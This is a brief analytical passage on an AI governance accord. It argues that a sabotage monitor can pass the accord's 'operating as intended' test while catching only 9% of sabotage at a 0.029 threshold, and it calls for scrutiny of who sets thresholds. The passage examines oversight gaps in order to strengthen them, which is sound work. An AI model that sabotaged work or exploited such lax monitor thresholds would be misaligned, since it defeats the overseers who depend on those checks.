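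Under the accord, both the internal team and the outside assessor examine whether monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A monitor can meet that test and still be inadequate. If the approver in the threshold dispute had accepted a threshold of 0.029, the monitor would have operated as intended while catching only 9% of sabotage. A useful assessment also has to establish who chose the threshold, what they knew about the sabotage it would miss and whether anyone independent could have stopped them.
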